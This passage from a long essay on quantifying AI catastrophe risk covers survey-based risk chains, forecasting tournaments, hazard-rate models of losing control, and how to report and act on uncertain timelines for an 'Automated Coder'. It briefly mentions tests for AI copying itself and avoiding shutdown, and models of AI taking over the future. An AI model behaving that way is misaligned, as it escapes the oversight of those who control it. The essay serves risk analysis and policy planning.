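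The estimates differ because respondents disagree about the dates. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that uses only medians, the solution always comes slightly too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and the race model includes their answers.

Some of the fall comes from runs in which another disaster strikes before AI can, which is not good news. The race also treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, and assumes that it is limited by time, when the limit could be money or expertise. Froolow acknowledged that Carlsmith's simpler model avoids these assumptions. There may also be some double counting, because survey answers about how hard alignment is could already allow for future research, though the survey reduced this overlap by asking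 only whether alignment would be harder "initially". Even so, this one plausible change to one assumption removed about a third of the risk.

### 1.6% or 9.7%

In the other study, Froolow kept the chain but questioned the use of a single number for each step. Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. A single low answer pulls the product down, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

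About half of the simulated products were below 3%, while around 5% of them were at least 50%. The average of such a skewed set depends heavily on the formula. The arithmetic mean was 9.7%, and the geometric mean of odds, which Froolow reported as the headline figure, was 1.6%. In the comments under the study, Froolow also gave the results of multiplying each person's own answers together without shuffling.

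| Treatment of the survey answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Shuffle answers between people, multiply, take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Shuffle, multiply, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

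The geometric mean of odds gives both the highest and the lowest figure in the table, depending on whether the analyst applies it before or after multiplying the steps' probabilities. Drawing those probabilities at random does not itself lower the arithmetic mean, because the average of a product of independent draws equals the product of their averages.

Critics focused on the shuffling. One imagined two forecasters, Aida, who gives every step 10%, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Shuffling their answers assumes that Aida could be right about half the steps and Bjorn about the other half, and the average falls to under 3%. But people who differ this consistently probably hold different views of the world, so evidence against Bjorn on the first step should count against him on the rest. Froolow checked for correlations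 between the answers and found few, but agreed that this was where a critical flaw would most likely be. In the table, shuffling cuts the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.7%, which suggests that the choice to shuffle matters.

Other critics asked which average suits a decision. If the answers describe rival possible worlds, the arithmetic mean is the right one, as it is for rival models. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs 5% as much as the catastrophe would. It is worth buying if the risk is 9.7%, but not if it is 1.6%. By the same reasoning, the 17.3% figure is even better, because it keeps each person's view of the world intact. However, all of these figures summarise the opinions of 42 volunteers, and the choice of average can't correct for who volunteered.

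Froolow cared less about the average risk than about the spread. An average of 10% can come from an even split between 1% and 19%, or from a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. Froolow recommended that funders plan separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world and pay to find out which one we are in. One critic pointed out that this advice depends on what causes the spread. If the cause is uncertainty about how hard alignment is, nobody can change the answer, and finding out early is valuable. If the cause is uncertainty about whether careless companies will be able to build powerful AI, a government can shift the odds between the two worlds, and work that looks wasted in both may be worth doing because it shifts those odds.

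### How far judgments differ

Froolow's respondents were mostly people who already thought about AI risk a lot. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with a broader group, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks, who wrote arguments for their forecasts and tried to persuade one another over several months. These are the median forecasts for 2100 from the superforecasters and from the tournament's AI experts, as Hadshar and the institute reported them:

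| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither event is the same as Carlsmith's, which includes futures where people survive but have no power. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to events decades away. Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks.

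The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in spring 2023 between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the concerned group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%.

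The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. A strong candidate was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. Most of the disagreement will therefore probably remain, whatever happens by 2030.

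Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed about the steps in between and how quickly those steps would happen. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

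The institute reported that the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. This seems odd given Carlsmith's model, in which more steps mean less risk. A reader noticed that the concerned group began the summary of its own position by claiming that many things must go right to avoid extinction, and that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the same position. If so, the two groups were partly disagreeing about whether to use Soares's structure or Carlsmith's, without identifying that as a point of disagreement.

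### How timelines feed into risk

Risk depends on timelines because safety researchers need time. An analyst can divide the future into periods and add up

risk = Σ P(powerful AI arrives in period t) × P(catastrophe, given arrival in period t)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if powerful AI arrives before 2030, 20% if it arrives in the 2030s and 10% if it arrives later. A forecaster who gives those periods probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gets a total risk of 31%. Another who gives them 10%, 30% and 60% gets 16%. The first estimate is nearly twice the second only because the forecasters have different timelines.

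In the studies above, the estimated risk also depends on when AI arrives. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. In Froolow's race, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

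Taken literally, the superforecasters' two figures imply at most a 23% chance of AGI by 2070. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's LEAP panel put the chance of AGI by 2047 at about 40%. If they still accepted the 1%, the newer timeline alone would raise their extinction estimate to at least 0.4%. This comparison is rough, because the panel and the tournament defined AGI differently and the medians come from different people.

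The arrival date of transformative AI may affect risk less than the time researchers have with nearly dangerous systems. Carlsmith expected years of work with such systems, with experiments becoming increasingly informative. If AI speeds up AI research, those years could shrink to months even if the first milestone arrives late. A risk model should therefore include takeoff speed as well as the arrival date.

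### Risk models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models of misuse, such as criminals using AI to hack, keep Carlsmith's chain of steps but tie the steps to measurements. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes dividing each path to harm into measurable steps and asking experts how an AI system's test scores change the chance of success at each one. In a cyberattack, for example, the bottleneck might be moving through a large codebase after breaking in.

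*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm from attacks without AI, then adjusts the attack steps to reflect AI's performance on hacking tests. It represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. Repeated sampling from the network gives a distribution of harm and shows which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. This breakdown covers only the numbers inside the network, so it can't show whether the network leaves out a path.

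A network can represent the dependence that Carlsmith and Soares argued about. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also recommends copulas, functions that describe how several uncertain quantities vary together. But an analyst still has to decide which events depend on which. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists the structure of risk models among five groups of unresolved questions.

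Models of losing control of AI have moved from chains of events to hazard rates. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 0.12 gives about 11%. The paper distinguishes state hazard, the danger of a model of a given capability existing, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one.

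Reducing the two hazards can require opposite policies. In an invented example, reaching superintelligence takes ten steps with a hazard of 0.1 each, and every month adds a state hazard of 0.02. Taking the steps over 12 months gives a total hazard of 1.24 and a 71% chance of catastrophe. Spreading them over 24 months gives a 62% chance if the extra safety research halves the hazard of each step, but 77% if the research has no effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calls the productivity of safety research its central unknown, because nobody has measured how much such research reduces hazard.

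*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) handles that unknown by working backwards from a scenario. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. The risk falls to 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction if computing power stopped growing while safety research continued. This reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. If each further year of pause cut the hazard by the same proportion, a two-year pause would bring the risk down to 17%. The paper presents its inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, and the benefit of a pause follows directly from them.

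*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tests how much the starting figure matters. It models three racing labs that share the danger they create, and compares the race with a rule that binds all three.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if the labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule (50% when racing) | 0.06% | 0.72% |

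The benefit of the rule falls from 69 points to 21, but the rule cuts research to under 1% in both cases, so the policy conclusion is much less sensitive to the input than the risk estimate is. The conclusion does depend on the model's structure, because the model cannot reproduce labs racing at the assumed rate if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the researchers' estimates for that case would probably be higher, but some researchers may hold views that the model cannot represent.

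All three of these 2026 papers take the 75% from the same worked example by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds that Ryan Greenblatt also gave 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, but his estimate may not be independent, because the project has relied on his estimates before.

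## Should forecasters report a range instead of one number?

Several papers could repeat the same 75% estimate without the doubts behind it, because a single number is easier to copy. A range conveys some of that doubt. But "the range" of a forecast can mean several different things, and a reader who confuses them can end up far too confident.

### Three ranges from the same forecasts

In August 2026 the three AI Futures Project authors each forecast the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues published these percentiles:

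| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One range a forecaster could report is the 80% interval of a single pooled forecast. Averaging the three probabilities at each date, with equal weights, gives a 10th percentile in early 2027, a median in the second half of 2028 and a 90th percentile around 2050. These percentiles depend on guesses about the shape of each curve between the published dates. The guesses hardly affect the early end of the range, but the published figures are consistent with a 90th percentile anywhere from 2035 to 2070.

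The span of the medians is much narrower, from November 2027 to January 2030. It measures how much the forecasters disagree about the middle of their forecasts, and it isn't designed to contain the true date with any particular probability. Under the pooled forecast, the Automated Coder has only about a one-in-three chance of arriving within those 26 months. If all three forecasters had chosen the same median, the span would be zero, even if each thought the true date could be decades away.

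The range of probabilities for a fixed date is different from the range of medians. For January 2030, Lifland gave 50%, Halstead gave 60%, and Kokotajlo's percentiles imply about 87%. A planner who has to be ready by a certain year needs the range for that year and cannot work it out from the medians.

The forecasters' revisions before and after August favour the wide intervals over the medians. Kokotajlo's two earlier medians, late 2029 and mid 2028, both lie inside his August interval. The November update makes an Automated Coder in the second half of 2027 plausible, and that period falls inside every interval in the table but mostly outside the range of the medians. This is only weak support for the intervals, though, because one as wide as Lifland's, at 43 years, is likely to contain the outcome anyway.

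### The case against exact numbers

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that the evidence can't support. His main example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how each major bill would change the federal budget. In March 2017 it estimated that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office said the estimate was uncertain but did not say by how much. Another economist had written in 1996 that for many estimates of the effect of tax changes, an honest analyst could report half or twice the published number.

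Manski proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the law requires a single number, the office can choose one within that range.

He also considers why experts prefer exact numbers. Some believe the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence for this as a general claim, since people vary a lot in how they handle it. Others say that a single number makes decisions simpler or helps people coordinate. Both can be true, and an AI company that plans its safety work around one early date does no harm as long as nobody mistakes that date for a forecast. But a decision based on one false number can be much worse than one that took more effort.

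Manski's own research method starts from assumptions weak enough for nearly everyone to accept, works out what they imply, and then adds stronger ones. The simple time-horizon forecasts of the Automated Coder, which start from METR's measurement in May 2026, show how this works:

| Assumptions | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| The horizon grows at one of three estimated rates, and may speed up or level off | August 2028 to never |
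| As above, but it does not level off before the required length | August 2028 to March 2032 |
| As above, and the slowest of the three rates is out of date | August 2028 to April 2030 |
| A steady four-month doubling time, and a one-year horizon is enough | June 2029 |

A reader who rejects an assumption can stop at the row above it. If a forecaster publishes only "June 2029", readers can't see that the date depends on every assumption in the table.

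In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the report recommends that they treat early AGI the same way. It also recommends deciding in advance which observations would make them reconsider. Its suggested triggers include an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's 50% time horizon had reached about a working week by November, so the first trigger could be only a doubling or two away.

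Planners who follow this advice still need probabilities. They can't prepare for everything, so they need at least a rough idea of which scenarios are plausible, and they have to divide a budget among those scenarios.

### Where the probability lies inside the range

A wide range can mislead readers even when it reflects the forecaster's real uncertainty. The pooled 80% interval for the arrival of an Automated Coder runs from early 2027 to about 2050. Someone who knew only that interval, and assumed the 80% was spread evenly over those 23 years, would put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at about 20%. In the pooled forecast, the chance is about 66%, because most of the probability lies in the first few years and the rest forms a long, thin tail. Forecasters who report an interval should therefore include at least the median.

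Wide ranges also make it easy for people to do what they already wanted to do. An official who wants to postpone a decision can accept a forecast of "some time between 2027 and 2050" and plan for 2045.

Many people who work on AI risk agree that forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive should span a broad range, but they disagree about how to plan for it. Some want plans for the whole range. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, governments, companies and public attitudes may be very different from today's, and slow projects, such as founding a research field, will have had time to produce results. A project that needs five years keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first.

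Others reply that most effort should still go to preparing for transformative AI to arrive early, even if that is unlikely, because there would be less time to prepare and few people are doing the work now. People preparing for arrival in 2040 can do some of their work later, with better information.

Both sides of this dispute can accept the same broad timeline, because they disagree about how much more an hour of work is worth if AI comes early. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and makes an hour of work worth five times as much. The early case then has a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the late case has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If returns to effort are logarithmic, the best plan divides effort in proportion to these weights, so 56% goes to the early case. With a multiplier of two, the early case gets only a third.

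Work that prepares for powerful AI to arrive early can also do harm if AI arrives late. Companies can use the claim that powerful AI is coming soon anyway to justify building it faster. And if people keep hearing the same year, they may dismiss the whole subject when that year passes without powerful AI.

### Belief as a set of probabilities

Averaging the August forecasts gives one probability for January 2030, while the theory of imprecise probability keeps the forecasts separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an imprecise belief as a set of probability distributions, and compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one of them. The lowest and highest probabilities the members assign are the lower and upper probabilities, here 50% and 87%. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

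The set contains more information than its two end points. Across its members, the chance that the milestone arrives by January 2030 ranges from 50% to 87%, and the chance that it doesn't ranges from 13% to 50%. Those intervals alone would allow 87% for the first and 50% for the second, but each member's two probabilities add up to 100%.

The usual motivation for reporting a range is a puzzle by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no single probability distribution fits both. If the probability of blue can be anything from zero to two-thirds,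 both choices reflect a reasonable preference for known odds.

Transformative AI looks more like the blue marbles than the red ones. But a set of probabilities can fail to narrow as evidence arrives. Suppose the committee gains a member who is certain that time horizons will level off and that the Automated Coder will never arrive. Evidence then appears that is four times as probable if the milestone is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Kokotajlo's 87% becomes 96% and Lifland's 50% becomes 80%, but the new member would stay at 0% after any amount of such evidence, so the committee's range widens from 0%–87% to 0%–96%. Bayesian model averaging would have reduced the new member's weight, but a bare set has no weights. One proposed repair is to expel members who gave the evidence a very low probability, which requires a rule for how low is too low.

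### Two bets nobody should refuse

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise beliefs. Someone tells you in advance that you will be offered two bets on the same proposition H, one straight after the other:

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 |

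Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish whatever you think of H. Anyone with a single probability for H will accept at least one, because bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60%, and bet B does if it is above 40%.

Now suppose your probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then runs from +$12.50 down to −$5, and that of bet B from −$7.50 up to +$10. If it is rational to refuse any bet whose expected value could be negative, you may refuse A and then B, giving up the $5 you would be certain to win by taking both. A ministry could do something similar by rejecting a programme that is worthwhile only if AI comes late, and then one that is worthwhile only if it comes early, each time because the experts disagree.

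Elga considers possible repairs. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to you, and you might as well have had a precise belief. You could let each choice narrow your belief, so that refusing A moves your interval to 60%–80%, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. Or you could plan to accept B after refusing A. But B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered you A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

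Elga's critics have two main replies. The first is that certain rules for imprecise beliefs do forbid refusing both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, corrected his treatment of one such rule, under which people choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. A bettor who follows it and looks ahead will take A, because she would then also take B and be sure of $5, whereas if she refused A she would refuse B too and get nothing. The second reply is that someone with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions, as Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and they show that the stricter rule has odd consequences in other problems.

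Elga's argument matters less for forecasting than it seems to. He objects to a single person giving "50% to 87%" as a belief about January 2030 with no rule for acting on it. He has no objection to an 80% interval of dates, because it comes from one precise distribution, and he allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably hold different precise probabilities. A group can report "50% to 87%" as a description of its disagreement, but whoever makes the decision will need a rule.

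### Scoring a range

A forecaster should not be able to escape criticism by being vague, so it matters whether anyone can score a range. Single probabilities can be scored with strictly proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.25 for reporting 50% or 70%.

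No single-number score can make honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster whose belief is a set of probabilities. If your belief is the interval from 50% to 70%, a report's expected score depends on which probability in the interval you use to calculate it, and so does which report is best.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes a way to reward forecasters for reporting a range honestly. The person using the forecast first tells the forecaster how they will turn the range into a decision, for example by averaging its members or by preparing for the worst one. This alone isn't enough. If the user always averages, reporting "50% to 70%" leads to the same decision as reporting "60%", so the forecaster gains nothing by revealing the range. The user therefore announces only the odds of using each method, then picks one at random. Both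 ends of the range then matter, and the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly. The method still needs an outcome to score, and there isn't one yet for transformative AI.

Intervals of dates are easier. A standard score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, with lower scores being better. In years, the August forecasts would score as follows:

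| Forecaster | Width of the interval | Score if the Automated Coder arrives in December 2027 | Score if it arrives in January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 3.3 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| Halstead | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Lifland | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

Lifland's interval would score best only if the milestone came after early 2052. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a date beyond 2070 should still report that interval, because shortening it would worsen their expected score. But the rule penalizes wide intervals, which answers the objection that they are a way of never being wrong. The score is most useful for a series of nearer milestones.

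### How readers take a range

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with four online experiments on 4,249 people and one experiment on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a minimum and a maximum, and some read instead that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives their average ratings for uncertainty and trust, where a higher rating means more of either.

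| Text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In one experiment, a numerical range made a number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in the number or its source, while a verbal caveat reduced trust in both. A second experiment mostly found the same, but the caveat did not reduce trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

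These results are encouraging for anyone thinking of publishing a range, but they concern facts about the present, and the unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the estimate. Readers might react differently to "2027 to 2070". In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, so readers without context may treat Kokotajlo's three-year interval and Lifland's 43-year interval much alike. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite research in which people's prior beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they thought the probability was spread inside a numerical range. A reader who already thinks AI is overhyped may well put most of the probability near 2070.

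Climate science has the most developed system for wording uncertainty, and Manski praises its openness. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms for probabilities in its reports. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

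On this scale, an Automated Coder by January 2030 was "about as likely as not" for Lifland and Halstead in August, and "likely" for Kokotajlo. The pooled 66% is on the boundary between the two categories. Confidence would have been low or medium at best, because all three forecasters used the same model with the same assumed pace of progress. Reporting likelihood and confidence separately is useful because a planner who reads "66%, low confidence" knows to expect revisions.

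Verbal probability terms are less useful than numbers. Psychologists led by David Budescu found that readers take the IPCC's terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps. Together with the results on verbal caveats, this is a good reason to lead with the number.

### What a decision needs

Manski argues that policymakers can choose sensibly using interval predictions and elementary decision theory. But different decision rules can lead to different choices from the same forecasts.

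Suppose a government is deciding in August 2026 how to prepare for an Automated Coder. It can wait, build up a programme in stages, or launch a crash programme. The invented costs below, in millions of dollars, include spending, damage from being unprepared, and waste from preparing too early for the wrong systems.

| Option | Cost if it arrives before 2030 | Cost if it arrives later or never |
|---|---|---|
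| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Staged programme | 75 | 55 |
| Crash programme | 60 | 90 |

An option's expected cost under each forecast is the average of these two costs, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities. For the staged programme under Lifland's forecast, it is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 55 = 65. An option's regret is its expected cost minus that of the best option under the same forecast. Waiting is best under Lifland's forecast, with an expected cost of 50, so the staged programme's regret is 15.

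| Option | Lifland (50%) | Halstead (60%) | Kokotajlo (87%) | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 60 | 87 | 66 | 23 |
| Staged programme | 65 | 67 | 72 | 68 | 15 |
| Crash programme | 75 | 72 | 64 | 70 | 25 |

A government that gives the forecasters equal weight and minimises expected cost will wait. If it minimises its largest regret instead, it will choose the staged programme, which is never very bad. The staged programme has the lowest expected cost only if the probability is between 69% and 70%, so a government that relied on a single probability would hardly ever choose it.

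Minimax regret needs no weights on the forecasters, but it is sensitive to which forecasters are included. If a sceptic who gives 20% were added, the staged programme's regret under that forecast would be 39, and the rule would switch to waiting. Extreme bounds analysis has the same weakness, because a single specification can decide the result. Expected cost depends on the weights. If the government gave Kokotajlo half the weight and the others a quarter each, the pooled probability would rise to 71% and the crash programme would have the lowest expected cost.

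Neither calculation allows for changing course. If November's news raised everyone's probability to 90%, the crash programme would cost least, at 63, and waiting would cost 90. A government with a staged programme already under way could presumably expand it faster than one starting from nothing. The tables leave out that advantage, which is what Sarma and colleagues mean when they recommend flexible and adaptive plans.

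Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed in the early 2000s, builds this kind of revision into the analysis. Analysts usually begin with a forecast and look for the best plan. Lempert's method begins with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

1. Propose a plan and decide what would count as failure.
2. Simulate it in thousands of futures that combine different assumptions, without first giving them probabilities.
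3. Search the results for the simplest description of the futures in which the plan fails.
4. Change the plan to cope with those futures, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it.
5. Compare the revised plans, and ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify the cost of avoiding them.

Suppose the staged programme needs two years before it offers any protection. The search would then show that it fails if the Automated Coder arrives before about September 2028. Under Lifland's August forecast the chance of that was about a third, and under Kokotajlo's it was about two-thirds. A government that would fix the flaw if the chance were above 10% doesn't need to know which forecast is right. It could shorten the first stage, or agree to expand the programme as soon as an outside assessor finds that AI is speeding up a leading company's research by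 half.

Analysts assign probabilities only at the end of this process, and only to the futures that matter to the plan. A rough range is often enough for these. The method doesn't remove structural uncertainty, because it can still miss a future that nobody thought to simulate, and people have to choose what counts as failure.

### A template for reporting a forecast

A useful report has to serve people with different decision rules. Someone minimising expected loss needs a pooled probability, someone minimising regret needs the separate forecasts, and someone using Lempert's method needs probabilities for dates the forecaster may not have anticipated. The table shows what to include, using the August forecast as an example.

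| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
| Conditions and date | Companies go as fast as is technically feasible; forecast made on 16 August 2026 |
| Pooled timeline, with the formula and weights | 10% by early 2027, 50% by the second half of 2028, 90% by about 2050 (probabilities averaged with equal weights) |
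| Probability by fixed dates, with the separate forecasts | By January 2030: 66% (50%, 60% and 87%) |
| Chance of a very late date or never | About 10% after 2050, including never |
| Assumptions that all the forecasts share | The same model and the same current pace of progress |
| Allowance for what the models leave out | Halstead: 70% by January 2030 from the model, 60% after his adjustment |
| What would change the forecast | An outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research |
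| Revisions | November 2026: all three forecasters expect the harder Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The row for conditions matters because forecasts can leave their assumptions unclear, as Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that theirs had. Their documentation implied that the dates allowed for a government slowdown, but some of them had explicitly assumed there wouldn't be one. Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend forecasting under several policies, because a single probability doesn't show a government whether its own actions would change the outcome. For the Automated Coder, that would mean a second column for a world in which companies or governments deliberately slow down.

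The table deliberately leaves out the span of the medians because readers are likely to mistake it for an uncertainty interval. The full set of curves should be available to anyone who wants a date that isn't in the table.

Most readers will see only one sentence about a forecast, so the forecaster should write it instead of leaving it to a journalist. For the August forecast, it could have been: "If companies go as fast as they can, there is about a 66% chance of an Automated Coder before 2030 (our three forecasts range from 50% to 87%), and about a 10% chance that it takes until after 2050."
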